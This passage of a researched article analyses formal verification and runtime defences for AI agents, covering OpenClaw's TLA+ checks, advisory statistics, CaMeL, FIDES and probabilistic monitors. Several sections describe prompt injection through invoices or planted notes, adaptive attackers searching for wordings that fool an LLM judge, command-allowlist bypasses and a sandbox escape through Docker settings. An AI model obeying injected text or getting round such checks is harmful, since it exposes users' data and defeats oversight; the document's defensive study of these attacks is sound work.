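The job also could not reveal when a check had stopped working. TLC ends with an error when it finds a violation, so the job used the setting `continue-on-error` to make GitHub ignore failures in step 5. As a result, the job succeeded whether or not TLC rejected the faulty copies. A better script would fail if TLC accepted a faulty copy. It would also confirm that TLC had reported the intended violation, since a typing mistake in the specification causes an error too.

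The list of runs contained mistakes, which nobody had much reason to look for because the results didn't count. One faulty target appeared twice, and `queue-drain` was listed among the faulty runs although it belonged with the passing ones. The job also left out `pairing-race`, which the documentation lists as a check on simultaneous pairing requests.

The drift comment also had problems. The job compared each proposal with the stored copies, so if developers changed a tool group without updating the specifications, every later proposal would get the same warning, even those unrelated to tools. If a changed group made one of the passing runs fail, GitHub would by default skip the remaining steps, so the developer would see a failed job without the comment explaining what had drifted. The title of the change that removed the job does not include a reason.

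vignesh07's suite was larger than the documentation suggests, since only 17 of the 51 targets that passed in the job appear on the documentation page. A January roadmap in Moltbot's *Formal Verification (Security Models)* included planned specifications of how the gateway authenticates users behind a proxy, and the job ran several targets with matching names. It also ran one called `elevated`, but nobody outside the project can now easily check whether that specification could have expressed the elevated-tool flaw.

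In the 30 May version of the page, OpenClaw still told readers to clone the repository and run TLC themselves. By 8 July, it was warning that GitHub returned "Repository not found" and suggesting that readers ask the maintainers for the current location before assuming the specifications had been removed. By 28 October, it had withdrawn the instructions and was describing the repository in the past tense. Copies may survive elsewhere, but the project no longer points to one. In the July and October versions, OpenClaw also says there is no CI integration "yet", which is true but omits that the project had built one and removed it.

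The page's wording grew stronger between May and July. In May, a machine-checked argument that OpenClaw enforces its security policy was still a goal, which the page called its "north star". According to the July version, the specifications "give a machine-checked argument" for the paths of highest risk. The project also changed "should enforce" to "enforces" in its description of the pairing store's limit. The caveats remained, but these are claims about the product, and the project made them when readers could no longer rerun the checks.

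### The 470 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues classified every advisory filed against OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the component at fault.

| Component | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy (allowlists and approvals) | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary (the sandbox) | 39 | 8.3% |
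| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The language model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 3 | 0.6% |
| Interface to the language model's provider | 2 | 0.4% |
| Communication between agents | 1 | 0.2% |

The language model's context and the provider interface account for 13 advisories. The other 457, or 97.2%, are in ordinary software. Skills are a borderline case because a skill is largely a text file that OpenClaw puts into the prompt. Excluding plugins and skills as well leaves 429 advisories, or 91% of the total.

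These figures show where people reported faults and don't measure the danger in each part of the software. Prompt injection seldom produces an advisory because there is usually no faulty line of code to fix, but an attacker may use it to reach a fault elsewhere. For example, Suwansathit and colleagues point out that attackers would need prompt injection to exploit some of the file-handling faults in OpenClaw's browser tools on a large scale, but they still classify these faults under the browser tools.

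A mistake that developers repeat can also produce many advisories. Thirteen of the advisories for messaging channels have the same cause, in adapters for different platforms. By contrast, a single malicious skill that could lead users to install malware came to light through an ordinary bug report.

The counts also depend on how hard people looked for vulnerabilities. Researchers filed about four advisories a day up to 16 February, about twelve a day for the rest of that month, and about five a day after that. OpenClaw's security is very unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. The ranking of components changed too. Command policy was the largest category in a February snapshot of 190 advisories, with 24%, but was third by April. Severity is a somewhat better guide to risk, and the gateway stands out by that measure, with 54 of its 121 advisories rated high or critical.

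### Faults a specification could show or hide

Although 97% of the advisories concern ordinary software, the share of faults that TLC could have found is unknown, because Suwansathit and colleagues did not sort the faults by whether a state machine could express them. Their examples include some that it could express and some that it could not.

| Fault in OpenClaw | Could a TLA+ specification show it? |
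|---|---|
| An allowlist accepts a name that users can change | Yes, if senders in the specification can change their names |
| An adapter accepts messages without checking the platform's signature | Yes, if the specification describes that adapter and an attacker can forge messages |
| A message from another agent's session counts as the user's own | Yes, if every message has a recorded origin |
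| The allowlist check misreads a command | Not if each command is a single value |
| Container settings expose the host to the sandbox | Not if the specification assumes that the sandbox holds |
| A file path leads outside its permitted folder | Rarely, because specifications seldom describe paths in such detail |
| A skill persuades the user to install malware | No, because the user acts outside OpenClaw |

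Model checkers are well suited to finding faults caused by changeable usernames, because these faults can take several steps to appear. Telegram gives every account a permanent number and lets people choose a username, which they can later give up. Suppose an owner puts @alice on the allowlist, Alice gives up the username, and a stranger registers it. The stranger can now give the agent instructions, even though nobody has changed the allowlist. OpenClaw's tests had confirmed that matching by username worked. When the developers removed the feature, they kept one of those tests and reversed its expected result.

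But even a specification that modeled names as changeable might well have missed this. OpenClaw had adapters for 15 platforms, and each had its own code for choosing which field identified the sender. An engineer would naturally write one action for receiving a message that checks the sender's permanent ID. That action would describe what several of the adapters should have done but didn't. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a single identity check shared by all the adapters, which would make the code safer and give the specification's action one piece of code to correspond to.

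TLC could also help with faults that are dangerous in combination. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three, which the developers fixed separately. A tool call could choose which gateway address OpenClaw connected to, the connection disclosed an access token, and the holder of a token could rewrite the rules on which commands needed approval. Together, these faults led from a tool call to control of the host. A specification would need variables for the token's holder and the current rules, with an invariant that only the owner changes the rules. Separate specifications of the components would be much less likely to reveal the combination.

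The misread commands are harder. OpenClaw decided whether a command was on the allowlist by parsing its text, and researchers found three unrelated ways for the result to differ from what the computer would do:

- The shell, the program that interprets commands, joins some broken lines that OpenClaw's parser read differently.
- Some programs contain many tools and choose one according to their first argument, so approving the program approved far more than the owner intended.
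- The policy banned certain options by their full names, but the programs also accept abbreviations.

Let p(t) be the command that the parser finds in a text t, and s(t) the command that actually runs. The guard tests whether p(t) is on the allowlist, but the owner cares about s(t). The earlier specification of the command tool represents a command as one value, which amounts to assuming that

p(t) = s(t) for every text t

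All three faults break this assumption, so none of them can occur in the specification. An engineer could let p(t) and s(t) differ arbitrarily, but TLC would then reject the design however good the parser was. It is more useful to state the equation as an assumption and test it separately, for instance with a fuzzer that compares how the parser and a real shell interpret each text. The developers' repairs moved OpenClaw towards refusing any command that the parser cannot interpret reliably. A refusal is safe even when it is unnecessary, so the parser no longer has to interpret every command.

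Many other faults involve details that TLA+ specifications usually leave out. In the February snapshot, 30 advisories concerned files and processes. Eight involved file paths, seven involved unusual ways of writing network addresses, seven let an attacker use up resources, and eight let unchecked text into the files that start system services. In a few of the path faults, the code checked a path before following the links in it. TLC is good at finding such ordering errors, but ordinary tests and fuzzing are more suitable for most of the 30.

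A specification that assumes the sandbox holds would have passed both before and after OpenClaw fixed its container faults. OpenClaw sent its sandbox settings to Docker, the software that runs the containers, without checking them. Some settings would have let the agent control Docker itself and so escape the sandbox. The repair added 691 lines and removed six, because OpenClaw had relied on Docker's defaults and had almost no checks of its own to correct.

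### Approvals that did not name a machine

One documented claim is close enough to a reported fault to compare directly. Since 26 January 2026, the documentation has stated that, in the model, approvals use tokens to prevent replay. On 2 March, OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) reported that an approval was not explicitly tied to the node it was for. If an owner approved a command for one machine, the approval could also be valid for another machine under the same gateway. Version 2026.2.23 stores the node's identity with each approval and rejects a command sent to a different node. The advisory rates the fault medium, at 6.9 out of 10.

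The specification below, which is not OpenClaw's, shows how a design can stop people from using an approval twice and still have this fault. `given` records the command and machine each approval is for, and `ran` records what the code did with it. `<<c, m>>` is a pair, and `given[a][1]` is its first entry, the command.

```
CONSTANTS Approvals, Commands, Machines, None
VARIABLES given, ran
vars == <<given, ran>>

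Init == /\ given = [a \in Approvals |-> None]
        /\ ran   = [a \in Approvals |-> None]

Give(a) == /\ given[a] = None
           /\ \E c \in Commands, m \in Machines :
                given' = [given EXCEPT ![a] = <<c, m>>]
           /\ UNCHANGED ran

Run(a)  == /\ given[a] # None
           /\ ran[a] = None
           /\ \E m \in Machines :
                ran' = [ran EXCEPT ![a] = <<given[a][1], m>>]
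           /\ UNCHANGED given

Next == \E a \in Approvals : Give(a) \/ Run(a)
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

RunsAsApproved == \A a \in Approvals :
    ran[a] # None => ran[a] = given[a]
```

The guard `ran[a] = None` limits each approval to one command, but `Run` takes only the command from the approval and accepts any machine. With one approval, one command and two machines, and the deadlock check off, the model has seven reachable states. In two of them, the command has run on a machine that the approval was not for. Adding the condition `m = given[a][2]` to `Run` leaves five reachable states, all of which satisfy the invariant.

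With only one machine, the faulty version has three states and passes the check. It would also pass if the engineer had left out machines and recorded only the command.

There are therefore several ways in which TLC could have passed OpenClaw's specification while the product had the fault:

- The specification had no variable for the machine.
- It had one, but TLC checked it with a single machine.
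- It tied each approval to a machine correctly, and the code did not.
- Its invariant concerned only using the same approval twice, which is a narrower meaning of "replay".

Without the text of the specification, nobody can tell which of these happened. In the third case, the code may have drifted from the specification or never matched it. OSV lists all earlier versions as affected, which suggests that the code never matched, but the same entry lists the version that introduced the fault as unknown. The extraction script could not have helped in any of these cases, because it compared tool groups.

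The repair did not prevent every change to a request after its approval. A second OSV advisory, *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026), covers approvals on nodes. Someone could reuse an approved request with different environment variables, which are settings that a program reads at startup and that can change its behavior. This fault was still present in version 2026.2.25, two releases after the one that added the machine. The advisory rates the fault's severity as low because most people who run OpenClaw alone do not depend on these approvals.

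Version 2026.2.26 ties an approval to the command and its arguments, the working directory, the agent and session, and a fingerprint of the environment variables. It also refuses approvals that lack this information, which earlier code checked with a looser match. An engineer could use this list of fields when writing a specification. Listing everything that can change a command's effect requires knowledge of the operating system, and TLA+ gives little help with it.

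OSV credits both findings to a researcher called tdjackey and does not mention the specifications. There seems to be no public report of the specifications uncovering a fault in OpenClaw. They may have helped without leaving a record, for example if a developer noticed a mistake while writing one and corrected the code. The faulty copies represent what the project calls realistic kinds of bug, but the documentation does not link any of them to an actual bug in OpenClaw.

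## Decisions left to the language model

In OpenClaw, a person approves commands. Codex and OpenHands let a language model do part of that job, and nearly every agent lets a language model choose which file to send or what to put in a summary. A specification can establish different things depending on which of four roles the language model plays.

| Role | Example | What the surrounding code can still guarantee |
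|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Requests payment of invoice 118 | Every invariant that TLC checked under arbitrary output |
| Judge | Decides whether the payment is legitimate | Only that the judge's answer was yes |
| Interpreter | Works out which file "the final budget" means | That the file and the recipient satisfy the rules |
| Author | Writes a new tool or edits the allowlist | Nothing about the new part, until someone specifies or confines it |

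The invoice specification already covers a proposer because it treats every request as arbitrary. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives designers a similar rule of thumb: whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do through a mistake or a prompt injection.

### A language model as judge

Suppose the company replaces the user's approval with a language model that reads each payment request and answers yes or no. In the specification, `Judge` takes the place of `Approve`:

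```
Judge == /\ request # None
         /\ \E verdict \in {"yes", "no"} :
              approved' = IF verdict = "yes"
                          THEN approved \cup {request}
                          ELSE approved
         /\ UNCHANGED <<request, paid>>
```

With three invoices, TLC still finds 82 states, and `PaidMeansApproved` holds in all of them. But the invariant now means only that the judge answered yes for every paid invoice. The company wants the agent to pay only legitimate invoices, which can be written as `paid \subseteq Legitimate`. If at least one of the three invoices is not legitimate, TLC finds a violation of this property in three steps: Output, Judge and Pay.

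The engineer can make the check pass by adding `verdict = "yes" => request \in Legitimate` to `Judge`. By doing so, the engineer assumes that the judge never approves a bad invoice, which is almost exactly what the check was meant to establish. That assumption is doubtful because the judge has to read the invoice, which may contain an injected instruction. Zheng and Zhang's prompt-integrity principle forbids outside text from changing control instructions, but code cannot enforce this principle inside a single prompt.

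A judge that can only refuse does not invalidate the proof. Suppose the code pays an invoice only if it comes from a known supplier, is for less than £50 and has the judge's approval. An attacker who controls the judge can block legitimate payments, but cannot cause one that breaks the other two conditions.

People make bad decisions too, but an attacker can practise on a copy of the language model, and has no copy of the user.

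### Sending the wrong file

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the final budget to her colleague Priya. The folder contains `budget-final` and `budget-final-v2`, and the second file also lists everyone's salary. The code checks that the email tool is on the allowlist, that Priya works at the company and that the user may read the file. If the agent sends the version with the salaries, all three conditions are still true, so the invariants hold.

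The agent may have misread the request, or someone may have planted a note in the folder saying that v2 is the version to send. The code receives the same tool call in both cases.

A stricter rule would prevent some of these mistakes. If each file has a list of permitted readers and Priya is not on the list for v2, the code can block the email without knowing why the agent chose that file. But if Priya may read both files and the agent sends her last year's budget, access rules won't prevent the mistake, because the specification has no variable for which file the user meant. An approval prompt that shows the file's contents gives the user a chance to notice the error.

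### Writing configuration, tools or code

An agent that writes code can change the system the engineer specified. For example, it could add `pay_batch` to the invoice software while the specification's `Next` stayed the same. Configuration changes are easier to handle, because a specification can keep the allowlist in a variable and let the language model's output change it.

New instructions can have much the same effect as new code. Christodorescu and colleagues liken an agent that picks up instructions as it works to a web page that loads scripts. Browsers restrict scripts by origin and can isolate third-party content. Agents have no equivalent protection when they load Anthropic's skills or add-ons from OpenClaw's ClawHub. The origin of an instruction is hard to establish, and any separation between instructions is at best probabilistic.

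An engineer can confine generated code instead of specifying it. If the code has no credentials and can act only through the existing guards, it can only propose actions, so the arbitrary-output argument covers it. This assumes that the code cannot escape the sandbox and that the agent cannot edit the guards.

### Whether a low error rate is enough

A judge that is right 99% of the time may sound good enough. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 attempts is

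1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

| Error rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

This calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. That assumption can fail because the 1% is an average over test requests, and the judge may refuse most wordings every time and accept a few every time. In that case, repeating a wording that failed gains nothing, so 63% is too high. But an adaptive attacker, who changes the wording after each refusal, may find one that works and then reuse it with a success rate close to 100%.

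An attacker with a language model similar to the company's judge can privately try a million wordings on their own model and send the company only the best one. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that search and optimisation techniques can efficiently find inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. They doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on a component that only usually works.

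A second judge helps less than you would expect from multiplying the two error rates, because language models with similar training may accept the same wording. Two error rates of 1% multiply to 0.01% only if the errors are independent. Low error rates are more useful against accidents than against attackers, who can adapt.

### Probabilistic model checking

TLC treats each step as either possible or impossible. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM, also takes the probability of each step and calculates how likely the system is to reach a bad state. The description of the system is often a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

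Consider a household agent that must not leave a lit stove unattended for too long. Suppose that when it is in the kitchen, its next step is to turn the stove off with probability 0.8 or to leave the room with probability 0.2. Once outside, it returns with probability 0.7 or stays away too long with probability 0.3. Let k be the chance of an eventual violation from the kitchen, and a the chance from outside. Then

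k = 0.2a

a = 0.7k + 0.3

which gives k ≈ 0.07 and a ≈ 0.35. The agent is 93% likely to stay safe while it is in the kitchen, but only 65% likely once it has left.

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use a chain like this to monitor agents. Their system, also known as Pro2Guard, works as follows:

1. An engineer chooses facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on. Each possible combination of facts is a state.
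2. Software records the agent's runs and counts how often each state follows each other state. It adds one to the count for every plausible transition, so that a transition missing from the records does not get a probability of zero.
3. While the agent works, the monitor looks up the probability, calculated with PRISM, that the agent will stay safe from its current state.
4. If that probability is below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

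With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor would step in as soon as the agent in the example left the kitchen. Wang and Wei tested the system on simulated household tasks, with an agent that used GPT-4o mini.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
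| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings were the best compromise. They cut unsafe behaviour by about 65% and preserved about 80% of the completed tasks.

Wang and Wei also tried the monitor on driving software that contains no language model. With a threshold of 0.7, it warned of violations up to 39 seconds ahead, but it raised an alarm in every safe scenario. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 16 seconds, depending on the scenario.

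The method's statistical guarantee requires more data than the tests used. In the household experiments, 95% confidence that an estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one would require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. Wang and Wei used 30 per task, and present the results as a test of whether the monitor is useful with little data.

The guarantee also holds only if the engineer's chosen facts are enough to predict what happens next. If the agent's next action depends on an email it read ten steps earlier, the chain may give the wrong probability. Prompt injection makes this worse, because an injected instruction can turn a step the agent takes once in a hundred runs into one it takes every time. Neither experiment included such an attack.

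### CaMeL

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, have code make the decision. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that both use Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which keeps untrusted text away from the language model that chooses the tool calls.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works:

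1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes its tool calls.
3. If the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a "quarantined" language model reads the text and returns the fact in a fixed format. This language model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.
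5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

In one example, an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and message him about a meeting at 3pm. The three-line program reads the channel, has the quarantined language model extract the address, and sends the message. An attacker who posts in the channel may be able to change the extracted address, but cannot add a line to the program. Since the address came from an untrusted source, a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message.

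The same policy blocks the message even when the address is correct, so the system completes fewer tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, without any attacks, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. CaMeL completed 49 of the tasks. In 22 others the program did not do what the user wanted, and policies blocked most of the remaining 26. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, but its reference for that figure is to a different paper.

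### FIDES

FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the language model chooses one tool call at a time. Only CaMeL writes a program first, although Christodorescu and colleagues describe both FIDES and CaMeL that way. According to *SPA* (2026), FIDES maintains a label for everything the planning language model has seen so far, while CaMeL attaches capabilities to individual values.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a set of permitted readers. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. Anything derived from both x and y has the readers

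readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one file, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. Two rules use these labels:

- A tool call with important consequences may run only if everything that led to it is trusted.
- Data x may go to a channel c only if readers(c) ⊆ readers(x).

In an ordinary agent, one untrusted email makes the rest of the conversation untrusted, and the first rule then blocks almost every useful action. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. If the user wants to send a colleague a summary of three emails, the planner can have an isolated language model write the summary into a second variable and pass that variable to the messaging tool. A policy can allow the tool to send this untrusted summary to the trusted recipient.

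Other tasks depend on what an email contains. If the user wants the agent to create a calendar event only when someone has requested a meeting, FIDES can restrict the isolated language model's answer to true or false, so an attacker can influence only one bit of what the planner sees. Costa and colleagues did not use such restrictions in their experiments.

In those experiments, with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies. With policies, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. These counts exclude a few cases that AgentDojo scored as successes but that, on inspection, the policies had blocked or permitted by design.

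The zero depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. Their result shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but they did not test whether engineers would label fields correctly without knowing the attacks.

Policies were enough to stop the attacks, so the advantage of FIDES is that it completes more tasks. The table gives completion rates without attacks, and its last column is the plain average of the four settings.

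| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 61% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

FIDES was eight percentage points better than the ordinary agent with policies, but 34 points worse than the unprotected one. With OpenAI's o1, its lead over the ordinary agent with policies rose to 16 points, partly because o1 handled the variables better. Current language models would probably do better still, but some refusals would remain because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are designed to prevent.

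In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework.

### What the labels leave unprotected

Costa and colleagues show that their method can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy, which means that a sequence of steps never copies a secret into public data. Formally, if g is the sequence's effect on stored data, and two sets of data d₁ and d₂ have the same public part, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also have the same public part.

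The property does not cover which steps the agent chooses. If an agent reads a medical record and then posts "running late" only when the patient is ill, the post contains nothing secret, but anyone who knows the pattern can infer that the patient is ill. Costa and colleagues considered requiring non-interference, which would prevent this leak but would also forbid almost any public action after the agent had read a secret.

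Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks in CaMeL. If a program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits, even though the program sends no secret data. They also object that CaMeL trusts the user's whole request, although an attacker may have persuaded the user to paste something into it. A summary can also pass an attacker's instruction on to the user, who may then forward a confidential file by hand. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and support their proposed fixes mostly with analogies and internal tests.

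Neither design would reliably prevent Priya from receiving the wrong budget. Reader labels would stop the email if she is not allowed to see the salaries. If she is allowed to read both files, the recipient is trusted and the access rule is satisfied, but a language model still chooses the file.

Labels can also spread until they block harmless work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues studied this "label creep" in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) by simulating groups of agents, without running a language model. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduce sensitive data or happen after the agent has seen some. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, passing all messages through one coordinator raised that share by about five percentage points over the best possible layout. Adding direct connections and giving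 the sensitive tools to a few agents both helped, but no layout eliminated the problem.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels, which they call declassification. If a language model decides when to remove a label, the guarantee again depends on the model deciding correctly. A fixed rule, such as accepting only a true-or-false answer, keeps the decision in code.

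Other successors try to complete tasks that the security checks would otherwise stop, or to strengthen the enforcement. When a check blocks a tool call, *APPA* (2026) searches for a permitted way to continue while keeping the strict labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences and provides a formally verified interpreter, tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

### Model checking each plan

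CaMeLoT adds the model checker nuXmv to CaMeL. Because CaMeL's program exists before any tool runs, software can translate it into a state machine and check it with nuXmv. The program that messages Bob becomes a state machine with five states. Its third line violates the requirement that every message have a trusted recipient, so the privileged language model receives the counterexample and can revise the program.

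The agent writes a new program for each task, and CaMeLoT derives a new specification from each program. This partly solves the problem of a language model that writes code. It is possible because CaMeL's restricted Python excludes features that would be hard to translate, such as arbitrary `while` loops.

CaMeLoT can also check some liveness properties, for instance that a security agent eventually resolves or escalates every incident ticket it opens. These properties fail when the model is allowed to output anything, but CaMeLoT can check them because it examines one particular program. A pass shows that the program includes the necessary step, but not that the tool will work when the program calls it.

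Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty plans for a security agent, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. This was expected, because they had chosen rules that go beyond CaMeL's policies. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL applies to AgentDojo's tasks. The other six depend on facts available only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file.

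### Checking a formal policy at run time

A runtime monitor can use those facts. It sits between the language model and the tools, records the history the policy needs, and checks each call before it runs. To enforce "never post publicly after reading a customer's file", the monitor needs one variable, which it sets when the agent reads such a file. It then blocks every later request to post publicly.

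A monitor checks only the real system's behaviour as it happens, so it needs no bounds on the number of agents or messages. But it can miss actions that do not pass through it, and it cannot show in advance that a policy will leave the agent stuck. It also cannot enforce a liveness property just by blocking calls.

Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on agents, but found that existing guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. The choice of policy also greatly affects how many tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a monitor called FORGE to enforce two policies on AgentDojo's built-in agent, which used GPT-4o. In both cases, AgentDojo's own defence also limited the agent to tools that seemed relevant to the request. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5%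 under a policy based on where data came from. With only AgentDojo's defence, it completed 83.7%. Completion rates alone are not enough to judge which policy is better, because a policy that allowed everything would block no tasks.

Someone also has to write the policy in a formal language. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models translated plain-language descriptions into a planning language with the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. To reduce this risk when extracting requirements from a user's request, CaMeLoT has the language model pick from ten fixed forms, such as "b only after a", while ordinary code rejects unknown tools and writes the formula. The resulting requirement is well formed but can still differ from what the user meant.

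### The dispute over provably safe AI

Some researchers want to extend the principle of checking an AI's output with code far beyond agents. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed "provably safe AI" in September 2023. In the post *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) argue that powerful AI will be able to exploit flaws throughout today's software, hardware and social institutions. They want AI to generate replacements for vulnerable systems, along with proofs that the replacements are safe. A separate program could check each proof, so nobody would have to understand the AI that produced it. In the discussion below the post, Omohundro adds that an AI that cannot supply such a proof should not act in dangerous settings.

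Andrew Dickson objects in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) that the physical world is too hard to specify. Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a related problem in the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, asking what a safety specification for a biology laboratory would look like if it had to prevent dangerous outcomes without stopping valuable research. A commenter with experience in cryptography recalls that researchers in that field needed decades to define concepts that seem much simpler.

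Omohundro replies that every security claim holds only against a stated class of attackers, and that engineers already use fairly formal rules that researchers could ground in physics. He accepts that an attacker may violate the assumptions behind those rules, for instance by tampering with the manufacture of a steel beam, so the formal description must cover such attacks. Another critic thinks that demanding proofs for every dangerous use would make an AI hopelessly uncompetitive.

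Later progress, such as AlphaProof Code, supports Goldhaber and Omohundro's expectation that AI would become good at writing proofs. It is weaker as an answer to the objection about specifications. The fault in the Lean runtime lay outside what lean-zip's proofs covered, even though everything involved was software. An agent's permission check is a much easier case than a laboratory, because the program itself stores the approvals and credentials that the check depends on.

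Hatfield-Dodds bet a supporter of the programme $10,000 against $1,000 over one of its proposed projects, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three physical copies by the end of 2026. The supporter wins if the locks exist by then and credible attempts to pick one have failed by the end of 2027. In a later comment, the supporter put the chance of meeting the first deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.
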